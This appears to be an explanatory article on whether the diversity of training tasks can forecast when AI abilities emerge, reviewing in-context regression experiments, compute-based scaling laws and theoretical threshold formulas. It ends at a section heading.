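# Forecasting when AI abilities appear from the diversity of training tasks

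## What does it mean to forecast an ability from task diversity?

Task diversity is the number of different tasks in an AI model's training data and how much those tasks differ from one another. In several controlled experiments, models trained on only a few tasks could handle only those tasks, while models trained on enough different tasks could also handle new ones. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found such a change in small networks that solved regression problems, and called the point where it occurs the task diversity threshold. If large AI systems have similar thresholds, tracking the diversity of their training tasks might let forecasters predict an ability before any test could detect it. Forecasters mostly rely instead on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations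 used to train a model.

### How models learn

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, measures its error (the loss) and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next.

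Developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts. They then refine the model for its intended uses, which is called post-training. One form of post-training is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on written instructions paired with good answers, so that it learns to do what a user asks. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The program in which a model acts and receives its score is called an environment.

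A model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a user who types three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, will usually get its translation back. Raventós and colleagues note that this ability emerges from pre-training on next-token prediction, without anyone programming it in. Meta-learning is the older and broader idea of training a model on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. A researcher might train an image classifier on thousands of small sorting problems, each with its own categories, and then test it on categories it has not seen.

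### Tasks, examples and data

A task is one rule or goal that a model must learn or infer. Depending on the experiment, it may be one regression line, one instruction or one game level. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, give a general form that fits three common set-ups. Each task is a function with its own parameters, and a broad distribution covers all possible tasks. The experimenter draws a fixed number of tasks from that distribution, trains the model on those alone, and tests it on newly drawn tasks. Task diversity is the number of training tasks.

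Their simplest set-up uses urns. Each urn holds its own mix of coloured balls, and the model predicts the colour of the next ball from a run of draws from one urn. A memorising solution estimates how likely each training urn is to have produced the draws and weights their stored mixes accordingly. A generalising solution predicts from the colour counts in the draws. Suppose that training contained two urns, one with 50% red balls and one with 20%, and that the test urn has 80%. After eight reds in ten draws, the memorising solution gives almost all the weight to the 50% urn, so it puts the chance of another red at about 50%. The generalising solution adds one imaginary ball of each colour to its count and gets 9 out of 12, or 75%. The memorising solution would be more accurate on the two training urns, so a model that is only ever given those two does better by memorising them. Past the task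 diversity threshold, a trained model can also make good predictions for urns that were not in its training.

The number of tasks is easy to confuse with the number of examples per task or with the total amount of data, which is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of examples per task. A data set of one million examples could hold 100 tasks with 10,000 examples each, or 100,000 tasks with 10 examples each. Knowing the total is therefore not enough to determine how many tasks there are, or whether that number rose when the data set grew to ten million examples.

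Raventós and colleagues varied these quantities separately, so they could add data while keeping the number of tasks fixed. The extra data made the models worse on new tasks below their threshold and better above it. A forecaster who looked only at the size of the data set therefore couldn't have predicted whether more data would help or hurt.

A count of tasks also doesn't measure how much the tasks differ. A thousand regression lines with nearly the same slope offer less variety than a hundred with widely varying slopes. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats this spread as a second axis of task diversity, measured by how much of the space of possible tasks the training tasks cover. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes another definition, based on low-dimensional subspaces, which are flat slices through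 a larger space. So two experiments reporting an effect of "task diversity" may have varied different things.

### Why forecasters use compute

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about half a million of these chips a week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year.

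A short formula gives the total for a language model. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, write it as

C = 6BNT

where N is the size of the model (its number of weights), T is the number of training steps and B is the number of tokens in each step. BT is therefore the number of tokens the model reads. The largest model in Delphi, an open family of language models, has 25 billion weights and read 600 billion tokens, as the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* records. The formula gives 9 × 10²² FLOP, close to the 10²³ on the card.

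The formula doesn't depend on what the tokens contain. If each of the million examples is 100 tokens long and a model with 100 million weights makes one pass over them, training takes 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP whether the examples cover 100 tasks or 100,000.

Compute has real attractions all the same. It is a single number, it is cheap to calculate, and Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate it before training even begins. Regulators have built legal thresholds on it for much the same reasons. Above all, loss falls smoothly as compute rises. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) described the relation as a power law, in which each multiplication of the compute shrinks the loss by a steady factor. Bu and colleagues use the form

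L − L₀ = αC^β

where L is the loss at the end of training, L₀ is the part of it that no amount of compute removes, and small training runs supply α and β. In one of their fits β is −0.091, so ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 19%. The relation holds for models that keep the same ratio of tokens to weights. Forecasts on this basis can be very accurate. Marin's team registered a prediction for the largest Delphi model in advance, from models that had used 300 times less compute, and came within 0.2% of its final loss.

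### Why the onset of an ability stays uncertain

Loss is an average over all sorts of text, while an ability is success at something in particular, so the two can change very differently as models scale. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the Delphi models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores stayed at the noise floor until 10²² FLOP, and the 10²³ FLOP model then solved 25.9% of the problems. A standard forecast from models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP was 13 percentage points too low, and adding models up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. Nearly all the models in the fit were below the capability onset, the point at which performance first rises clearly above chance, so their scores were near zero and gave no trend to extrapolate.

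Other evidence supports this. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) forecast the pass rate of a model with 12 billion weights from models trained with less compute, and the forecasts were useful only when those models came within about a factor of 100 of its compute. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 test tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell in 18 of them, or 39%. In the rest, scores were noisy, flat, erratic or falling, or they jumped suddenly. Researchers dispute how many of these jumps result from the choice of metric, but a forecaster has to deal with them either way.

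Better methods can recover some of the missing signal. van Adrichem and colleagues gave a stronger model the worked solutions and let it influence each token that a small Delphi model wrote. With help of varying strength, even weak models scored above zero, and a forecast from models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP came within 3 points of the true GSM8K score. This is a large improvement, but it requires a benchmark with known solutions, or at least a stronger model, and neither may exist for an ability that no system yet has.

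Refining the curve further will not account for differences in training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding that models with the same pre-training loss have the same capabilities, as long as the pre-training data stay fixed. When the data change, equal loss no longer guarantees equal capabilities. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models with equal compute but different training data scored differently on two common benchmarks, HellaSwag and BBH. Post-training also matters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that instruction tuning and similar methods can shift performance substantially with no change in pre-training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such methods can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning itself usually adds only about 1%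 to the cost of training. The content of training therefore matters a great deal in ways that compute does not measure, and task diversity is one possible explanation.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak claim is that, of two models trained with the same compute, the one trained on more varied tasks will do better on held-out tasks, which are tasks kept out of training to use as a test. The HellaSwag and BBH results fit this claim but give it little support, since two bodies of text can differ in quality and subject as well as in variety. A proper test has to change the number of tasks and hold everything else fixed.

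The strong claim is that a measurable threshold exists and that someone can locate it before the ability appears. This requires more than the weak claim does. Performance on new tasks might improve gradually with diversity, which would make the weak claim true without any threshold. Or a threshold might exist but shift with the size of the model or the length of training, so that researchers could identify it only after crossing it. The weak claim is enough to help a developer decide what data to collect, but predicting when an ability will appear requires the strong claim.

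### What a forecast would need

Such a forecast needs a measure of task diversity, a known threshold, a rate of growth and a link to the ability of interest. Given the measure, the threshold and the rate, the arithmetic is short. If the training data hold M tasks today, the threshold lies at K tasks, and the number of tasks doubles every d years, then the time left is

t = d × log₂(K/M)

If training now includes 12,500 tasks, the number doubles every year, and an ability appears at 100,000 tasks, then the ability is three years away. If the true threshold is 400,000 tasks, it is five years away, and if the threshold is 25,000, it is one year away. Each factor of two in the threshold moves the date by one doubling time, so even a rough estimate would be useful, unless it were wrong by a factor of a thousand, which would move the date by about ten years.

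Task diversity is easy to measure in a laboratory because the experimenter chooses the number of tasks, but ordinary text isn't labelled by task. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to sort the contents of a large language corpus into tasks and measure their diversity. A page of legal advice might count as one task, as several (summarising, citing, arguing), or as part of one spread over a million pages.

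Experimenters find the threshold by training many models at different levels of task diversity and looking for the level at which performance on new tasks changes. This method works only once some of the models have the ability. A forecaster would have to derive the threshold from theory or estimate it for large models from small ones, and would need some reason to trust the result.

The available growth rates measure the total amount of training data, not the number of different tasks in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that training data sets have grown an average of 2.5-fold a year, but a data set can grow without including any new tasks. The same report describes limited and inconsistent transparency about what training data contain, so outsiders would have trouble counting tasks even if they agreed on how to do it.

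The link to a particular ability may be the hardest of the four to supply. A threshold for regression applies to new regression problems from the same family as those in training. But the abilities that people most want to forecast, such as finding flaws in software, draw on many kinds of task. A forecaster would have to know which training tasks contribute to the ability. For example, a hundred thousand new cooking instructions would presumably contribute very little to finding software flaws.

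## What did the linear regression experiments find?

Raventós and colleagues ran a controlled test of the weak claim on linear regression, the problem of finding the line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) that best fits a set of points. Linear regression is simple enough that they could calculate the best possible predictions, both for a predictor that knows only the training tasks and for one that must handle any task. They compared each trained model's predictions with both sets.

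### The set-up

In this experiment a task is a vector w of eight numbers, one slope for each of eight dimensions. An example of the task is an input x, also eight numbers, together with a target

y = w·x + ε

where w·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and ε is random noise with a variance of 0.25. A prompt holds 16 examples of one task. The model predicts each target from its input and the examples before it, so its first prediction is a blind guess and its sixteenth can draw on 15 examples.

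Before training, the experimenters drew M vectors from a standard normal distribution and used them as the only training tasks. Each prompt had new inputs and noise, so no prompt was repeated even though the tasks were. To test the model on new tasks, they drew new vectors from the same distribution.

The model was an 8-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It trained for 500,000 steps on 256 prompts per step, a total of 128 million prompts regardless of the number of tasks, M. Training therefore used the same compute with 64 tasks as with 32,768, but the number of prompts per task fell from 2 million to about 3,900.

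### Two reference predictors

The memorising solution for this problem has the name dMMSE, for "discrete minimum mean squared error". It estimates the task as a weighted average of the M training vectors:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M

pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / [exp(−E₁/2σ²) + … + exp(−E_M/2σ²)]

Here ŵ is the estimate, and wᵢ is the i-th training vector. Eᵢ is the total squared error that wᵢ makes on the examples seen so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The weight pᵢ is the probability that wᵢ produced the examples, given that one of the M vectors did. A vector that fits badly has a large Eᵢ, so it gets almost no weight. The predicted target is ŵ·x.

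The generalising solution is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is a table with one row for each input seen so far, and y is the list of their targets. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Without the term σ²I, the formula would give ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line. The term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, which helps when the examples are few or noisy. The formula does not use any of the training vectors.

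A one-dimensional case shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks are two lines through the origin with slopes 0.5 and −1, and the new task has a slope of 2. The prompt contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), which happen to have no noise, and the model must predict the target at x = 3. The correct answer is 6.

The slope of 0.5 has a total squared error of 1.5² + 3² = 11.25 on the two examples, and the slope of −1 has an error of 3² + 6² = 45. With σ² = 0.25, the weight on 0.5 is about 10²⁹ times the weight on −1, so dMMSE estimates a slope of 0.5 and predicts 1.5. More examples won't help, because no weighted average of 0.5 and −1 can exceed 0.5. In one dimension, the ridge formula divides the sum of xy by the sum of x² plus σ². This gives a slope of 10/5.25, or about 1.90, and a prediction of 5.7. More examples would bring the prediction closer to 6.

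On a training task, dMMSE is more accurate than ridge. If the true slope were 0.5 and the examples were (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), dMMSE would get the slope almost exactly right, while ridge would estimate 0.48. In general, dMMSE has the lowest possible average error on the M training tasks, while ridge has the lowest on tasks from the whole bell curve. Since training only reduces the error on training tasks, one would expect a well-trained model to end up close to dMMSE and therefore to fail on new tasks.

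### Where the behaviour changed

With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, the transformer's error closely tracked that of dMMSE, so it did very well on its training tasks and much worse than ridge on new ones. Above 64 tasks, the transformer began to move away from dMMSE and towards ridge, doing better than dMMSE on new tasks but worse on the tasks it had trained on.

Error on new tasks fell smoothly as the number of tasks rose, so this curve didn't show where the threshold was. Raventós and colleagues found it by checking what happened when a model received more data from the same tasks. They repeated the training with 512 and then 1,024 prompts per step, and measured the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of ridge. From 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, more data moved the transformer away from ridge. The effect reversed somewhere between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768)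 tasks, and beyond that point more data moved the transformer closer to ridge. The reversal happened in the same place when they doubled the number of training steps instead of the number of prompts per step.

The reversal is surprising because dMMSE has the lowest training loss on both sides of the threshold, yet above it, extra training data moved the model further from dMMSE. Raventós and colleagues infer that, with unlimited data for each task, the gradual drift from dMMSE to ridge would become an abrupt switch. This is an extrapolation from a few amounts of data, and it is complicated by the effect of training length. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, and Wurgaft and colleagues both found that, at intermediate numbers of tasks, models first behaved like ridge and later moved towards dMMSE, a pattern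 called transient generalisation.

The change from memorising to generalising seems robust. Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced it in linear regression, their urn problem and a classification problem. Raventós and colleagues repeated their own experiment with vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, and the threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks.

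These results support the weak claim, at least for regression. They also show that such a threshold differs from capability onset. The transformer began to beat dMMSE on new tasks at around 2⁶ training tasks, but the reversal came after 2¹⁴, eight doublings later. If the number of tasks doubled every year, that gap would be eight years. A forecaster who knew only the threshold would expect the model to become any good at new tasks much later than it did.

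### Simpler explanations

With 2¹⁵ training tasks, the transformer performed about as well as ridge on new tasks, while dMMSE, which represents a perfect memoriser, was still much worse. Memorisation therefore can't explain the transformer's performance at that number of tasks. With enough training tasks it could, because one of them would always be close to the new one. Carroll and colleagues point out that dMMSE converges to ridge as the number of training tasks grows.

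Another possibility is that the transformer stored the training tasks imprecisely, and that this happened to help. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a smoothed version of dMMSE, which replaces each training vector with a small cloud of vectors around it. Even with the cloud width chosen to give the lowest error on new tasks, smoothed dMMSE did worse than the transformer from 2¹³ training tasks onward.

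They also tested tasks that lie between two training tasks. They took a pair of training vectors, wᵢ and wⱼ, and mixed them in varying proportions:

αwᵢ + (1 − α)wⱼ

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves from one training task to the other, and near the middle it is usually far from any training task. The experimenters rescaled each mixture to the average length of the two task vectors, because mixtures near the middle would otherwise be unusually short. They then averaged the results over many pairs.

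dMMSE failed in the middle of the path with 2⁵, 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁵ tasks. With 2⁵ tasks, the transformer matched dMMSE along the whole path and did worse than ridge in the middle. With 2¹⁰ tasks, it beat dMMSE in the middle but was not as good as ridge. With 2¹⁵ tasks, it was as good as ridge even in the middle.

The networks' weights showed a similar pattern. The experimenters trained some smaller transformers on a fixed number of tasks and others on an unlimited supply of new ones. They then averaged the weights of one network of each kind and measured how much the loss rose above that of the two originals. It barely rose when the fixed number was about 2¹³ (8,192) or more, so training repeatedly on that many tasks could produce a network close to one trained only on new tasks. With fewer tasks the loss rose a lot, which suggests that the two networks had learned quite different solutions.

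### More dimensions

A forecast would require a rule for how the threshold changes between problems. Raventós and colleagues looked for one by raising the number of dimensions from 8 to 16 and then 32. They gave each prompt twice as many examples as there were dimensions, kept the signal-to-noise ratio constant, and used a larger, 12-layer transformer. The threshold was at roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks, so it roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled.

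The number of tasks required grew far more slowly than it would if a model needed a training task close to every possible new task. In that case, it would grow exponentially with dimension. A task vector with eight entries has 256 possible combinations of positive and negative signs, and one with 32 entries has about 4.3 billion. At 32 dimensions, a training set of 2¹⁶ (65,536) tasks therefore misses at least 99.99% of the combinations, yet this was about enough for the transformer to cross the threshold. In a further comparison at 2²⁰ tasks, dMMSE moved further from ridge as the dimension rose, while the transformer stayed about equally close to it.

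This is the most encouraging result in the paper for the strong claim. A forecaster could measure the threshold on small problems, see that it doubles when the dimension doubles, and predict a threshold of about 2¹⁷ tasks for 64 dimensions without training a model at that size. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) offers some theoretical support. It finds that a simplified transformer's error on new tasks starts to fall sharply at about one training task per dimension.

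Still, the rule is based on thresholds for three choices of dimension, each located only to within about a factor of two. The threshold also changed with model size and with weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, so the tasks alone don't determine it. It is also hard to say how many dimensions an ability such as programming would have.

### Spread instead of number

In all these experiments, the training tasks came from the same distribution as the test tasks, but real training data are unlikely to be such a fair sample. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, by Chase Goddard and colleagues, tests what happens when training covers only one region of the space of tasks.

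Each task is again a regression vector, this time with ten dimensions and a fixed length of 1, so the tasks form the surface of a sphere. The experimenters chose one point as a pole and drew training tasks only from a cap around it. A 15° cap is a small patch, a 90° cap is half the sphere, and a 180° cap is the whole sphere. They trained 12 transformers on caps from 15° to 180°, drawing a new task for every prompt so the number of training tasks was never a limit. They then tested each model on tasks from successive narrow bands, all the way to the opposite pole.

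Models trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside their cap and worse outside it. Models trained on larger caps did equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole, where they had seen no tasks. With noise in the targets, this change happened at about 135°. A predictor optimal for the training tasks would have given no weight to tasks outside the cap, so these models, too, did better on new tasks by departing from that optimum.

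However, specialising helped on short prompts. There, models trained on caps of up to about 90° beat ordinary least squares inside their own cap, because they had learned roughly where the answer would be.

A threshold of 120° is demanding because in ten dimensions, where most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the surface. The models generalised to tasks very unlike those in training, but only after training had covered nearly all of the space. In three dimensions the same cap covers only 75% of the surface, but the change still came at about 120°. Varying the number of layers from two to ten did not move the threshold either. The threshold for the spread of tasks therefore seems steadier than the threshold for the number of tasks, which rises with dimension.

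To see how spread and number interact, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models. They combined 12 cap sizes with 10 numbers of tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and ran every combination four times. They tested each model near the pole, inside its training cap, and near the opposite pole, and counted an error below 1% of the maximum as success. The resulting phase diagram, a map of which behaviour occurs under which conditions, has three regions:

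| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks near the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Failure | Failure |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Success | Failure |
| Many, from a wide cap | Success | Success |

The boundary for success near the opposite pole runs diagonally across the map, so success there depends on both the number of tasks and the width of the cap they are drawn from. With only a few tasks, a wide cap could even hurt, since models then did poorly inside the cap as well, perhaps because the tasks were too thinly scattered.

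Some of these models succeeded everywhere with 2,048 tasks or fewer, at most an eighth of the 2¹⁴ in the earlier experiments. The two results are compatible because the criteria differ. Goddard and colleagues tested whether the error was below a fixed cut-off, while Raventós and colleagues tested whether more data moved the model towards ridge. Anyone applying a threshold from one experiment to another would first have to check that both measured the same thing.

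### Directions that training never covered

Even a narrow cap contains tasks that vary in all ten dimensions. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested a harsher restriction. They confined 20-dimensional training inputs to a random ten-dimensional subspace, so ten directions never occurred in training. The transformers failed when test inputs included the missing directions, whereas ordinary least squares works equally well in any direction. Results were very similar when the restriction applied to the task vectors instead. Hill and colleagues conclude that the transformers had learned a method that works only on prompts like those in training, not a general method of regression.

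*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* gives a formula for this failure in a simplified transformer. If the training tasks cover q dimensions and the new tasks tilt out of them by an angle θ, then with long prompts the error is

q sin²(θ) + σ²

At θ = 0, the only remaining error comes from noise, even on tasks that combine the training directions in new ways. At θ = 90°, the error is as large as if the model always predicted zero. A standard six-layer transformer behaved the same way.

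In these experiments, a "new task" is therefore only a new combination of directions that training has already covered. A data set could grow from a thousand tasks to a billion without helping in a direction that none of them includes, which is a serious problem for any forecast based on the number of tasks.

### When a few tasks are enough

The count can also mislead in the opposite direction. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, repeated the regression experiment with a much simpler model that combines a fixed set of random features and can't learn new ones. It showed the same gradual change from memorising to generalising, but with fewer tasks. It moved away from the memorising solution at about 4 tasks and kept approaching ridge regression until about 64.

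Their explanation is that the generalising solution depends only on the average of the training tasks and how far they spread in each direction. Memorising also requires finer details, which models learn later. A larger random sample of tasks has an average and spread closer to those of the whole bell curve, and its finer irregularities are smaller. Both effects favour generalising. On this account, having more tasks matters mainly because it makes the sample look more like a bell curve.

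If this is right, a few carefully chosen tasks should work as well as a large number. Turnbull and Simon trained their simple model on four tasks in three dimensions, with an average of zero and an equal spread in every direction, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The model generalised almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion training prompts.

Turnbull and Simon then trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks in eight dimensions, with the same noise as in the original experiment. The sets differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. All the transformers first approached ridge regression. Those trained on ordinary random tasks then began to memorise, and those trained on sets with reduced kurtosis did so later. When the relevant kurtosis term was set to zero, the models kept generalising to the end of training. Although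 256 tasks is far below the threshold of 2¹⁴, whether the models kept generalising depended on which tasks were in the set. A threshold expressed as a number of tasks therefore applies only to tasks chosen in a particular way. Turnbull and Simon tested only regression with bell-curve inputs, so their explanation may not hold elsewhere.

### From regression to language

Raventós and colleagues are cautiously hopeful that their result extends to language. They suggest that if a moderate number of tasks is enough for regression, language models may be able to solve many tasks that look quite unlike their training text. They also advise developers who want better in-context learning to increase the variety of their data as well as the amount.

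But they propose no threshold for language, where their doubt about how to sort text into tasks still applies. In regression, two tasks differ if their vectors differ, and the experimenter has a list of all the tasks. Goddard and colleagues have a similar reservation about spread. The angle between two vectors is a natural measure of how similar two regression tasks are, but they say it is less clear how to measure similarity in more general problems. For example, there is no agreed way to measure how similar translating a poem is to fixing a bug.

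## Can the threshold be calculated in advance?

The strong claim requires finding a threshold before any model has crossed it, and researchers have proposed three formulas that might help. One gives a minimum number of tasks, another the point in training at which a model stops generalising, and the third the amount of data at which the memorising and generalising solutions each become worth learning.

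### One task per dimension

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, by Yue Lu and colleagues, replaces the transformer with a network simple enough to analyse exactly. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different parts of the prompt. Lu and colleagues kept one attention layer and removed the layers that normally process its output. They also removed the softmax, which normalises the weight given to each part of the prompt. Attention without this step is called linear attention.

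Leaving aside one small extra term, this network predicts the target for a new input x as

ŷ = x·Γu

u = (d/ℓ)(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_ℓ x_ℓ)

where d is the number of dimensions, ℓ is the number of examples in the prompt, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and target of the i-th example. An input that points the same way as the task vector tends to have a positive target, and one that points the opposite way tends to have a negative target. Adding up the inputs, each multiplied by its target, therefore gives a rough copy of the task vector, u. Γ is a table of about d² weights that corrects this rough copy, and it is the only thing that training can change.

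The prediction is linear in Γ, so training amounts to ridge regression, and Lu and colleagues could derive the average error for very large d. They let the number of examples per prompt and the number of tasks grow in proportion to d, and the number of training prompts in proportion to d². It takes about d examples to estimate a vector of d numbers, about d tasks to learn how tasks spread over d directions, and about d² prompts to fit d² weights.

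They measured memorisation by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. With D training tasks, long prompts, plenty of training data and little noise, the gap is approximately

1 − D/d if D is less than d

0 if D is greater than d

On this scale, a model that always predicted zero would have an error of about 1. In 100 dimensions, 50 tasks leave a gap of 0.5, 75 leave a gap of 0.25, and 100 leave none. With shorter prompts the change is less sharp, and at high diversity the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/D.

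The result arises because 50 task vectors can cover at most 50 independent directions. In 100 dimensions, on average half of a new task vector's squared length lies in directions those vectors don't cover, and the network has learned nothing about those directions. Once there are as many randomly drawn tasks as dimensions, they cover every direction.

### Why transformers needed far more tasks

In eight dimensions, this formula puts the transition at 8 tasks. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold of at least 2¹⁴ (16,384), which is about 2,000 times higher.

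Much of the difference probably arises because linear attention cannot calculate the exponential weights that dMMSE, the memorising solution, gives to the training tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, point out that the model of Lu and colleagues therefore never switches from generalising to memorising as its data grow. A full transformer can come close to dMMSE, so memorising can bring its training loss below that of the generalising solution even when the tasks cover every direction.

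The two groups also measure different things. Lu and colleagues ask when a model does equally well on new and old tasks, while Raventós and colleagues ask when more data stops pushing a model towards memorising. The eight-dimensional transformer had already begun to beat dMMSE on new tasks with around 64 training tasks, or eight per dimension, which is much closer to the formula's prediction.

The formula does better at predicting how the threshold grows with the number of dimensions. If the transition depends on D/d, then doubling the number of dimensions should double the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found roughly this, with a threshold of about 2,048 tasks per dimension each time. A forecaster could take the proportionality from the theory and measure the constant in a small experiment, but the constant might not hold for a larger model.

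Lu and colleagues also trained transformers with softmax attention in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap depended on D/d in nearly the same way in all three, and it approached zero at slightly less than one task per dimension. So full transformers can generalise from very few tasks, at least under some conditions. These networks had only 10d² training prompts (4,000 in 20 dimensions), compared with 128 million in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, so they may have had much less opportunity to memorise.

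Two solvable models from autumn 2026 add further conditions. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) studies tasks whose target is a curved function of w·x, and compares two networks on the same prompts. The first network applies attention to the 32 raw input numbers, then learns the shape of the curve. The second expands each input into 559 fixed features, then applies attention to those. The ratio that matters is the number of tasks divided by 32 for the first network and by 559 for the second.

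With 24 training tasks, these ratios are 0.75 and 0.04. After 1.2 million prompts, the errors on new tasks were 0.35 and 0.66, respectively, even though the network with 559 features was slightly better on the training tasks. The number of dimensions in the formula therefore depends partly on the model, and a forecaster could not determine it from the data alone.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, calculated the whole course of training for small networks, without assuming that the number of dimensions, d, is very large. Every prompt had its own task. In ten dimensions, training on 10 prompts raised the error on new tasks, while training on 100 lowered it throughout. Without weight decay, the networks generalised only when the number of prompts exceeded d². Ten tasks can cover ten dimensions, but the network needs about 100 prompts to set its roughly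 100 weights, so covering every dimension does not guarantee generalisation.

All this assumes that the training and test tasks come from the same distribution. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* that, for the same kind of network, adding training tasks can even raise the error when the distributions differ.

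### The odds of memorising

The competition that linear attention leaves out is central to the theory of Wurgaft and colleagues. They treat training as if it were weighing evidence for two hypotheses, the memorising solution and the generalising one. At any point in training, they describe the model's prediction as a weighted average:

p × (memorising prediction) + (1 − p) × (generalising prediction)

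p = 1/(1 + e^−η)

Here η is the natural logarithm of the odds of memorising over generalising. When η is 0, the two solutions get equal weight. When it is 2, memorising gets 88% of the weight, and when it is −2, it gets 12%. The theory's main formula is

η = γn^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC

where n is the number of training steps. ΔL is the average loss of the generalising solution on the training tasks minus that of the memorising solution, so it measures how much a model gains by memorising. ΔC measures how much more complex the memorising solution is:

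ΔC = ln 2 × (C_mem^β − C_gen^β)

C_mem and C_gen are the compressed sizes, in bits, of programs that carry out the two solutions. Only the memorising program has to include a table of all the training tasks, so C_mem grows with the number of tasks.

The other three symbols are constants that depend on the network and the type of problem. α describes how quickly the returns from further training diminish, γ converts training steps into an amount of evidence, and β sets how strongly the network favours simple solutions.

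The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of two hypotheses by how much better one explains the data than the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that each extra bit in a program halves its prior probability, after raising program length to the power β, which gives the term −ΔC. An ideal learner would gain ΔL of evidence from each sample. Real networks learn less efficiently, with a loss that falls as a power of training time, so n steps count for only γn^(1−α) samples and the evidence term is γn^(1−α)ΔL.

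Early in training the evidence is weak, so the preference for simplicity dominates and the model generalises. The evidence for memorising then accumulates until it outweighs the complexity term. Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which this happens:

γn^(1−α)ΔL = ΔC

n* = (ΔC/γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks delays the switch because it makes the memorising program longer, which raises ΔC, and makes memorising less advantageous, which lowers ΔL. For example, if α is 0.5 and adding tasks doubles ΔC and halves ΔL, the fraction ΔC/γΔL rises fourfold and n* rises 16-fold. If the two solutions became almost identical, ΔL would approach zero and the switch might never happen in practice.

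In this theory, the task diversity threshold is the number of tasks at which η is zero, and this number rises as training continues.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on their urn, regression and classification problems, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They fitted α, β and γ to the outputs of the trained transformers, using 80% of the combinations of task number and training time, and kept the other 20% for checking. In regression, the average R² was 0.97, meaning the formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions. The match was similarly close in the other two problems. The formula needs only three fitted constants, whereas an earlier method set the weights separately for each combination, which would have required over 900 numbers for many of the same experiments.

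The formula also predicted when models would switch to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues checked this with urns, training for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million steps with 512. The observed switching times grew more than proportionally with the number of urns, as the formula implied, although the last two switches came later than predicted.

The main weakness for forecasting is that α, β and γ come from transformers already trained on the same problem. The fitted values changed with the width of the network, so constants from a small model may not suit a large one. The held-out combinations came from the same grid of experiments as the fitted ones, so a good match on them is weak evidence about models far outside the grid.

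Two other gaps matter more because they prevent the formula from estimating when an ability will first appear, though it can estimate when one will disappear. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and tested it on sequences from the training tasks and left its extension to new tasks for future work. The formula also doesn't cover the earliest part of training, before the model resembles either solution. Applied there, it would imply that an untrained network already generalises.

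### How much data each solution needs

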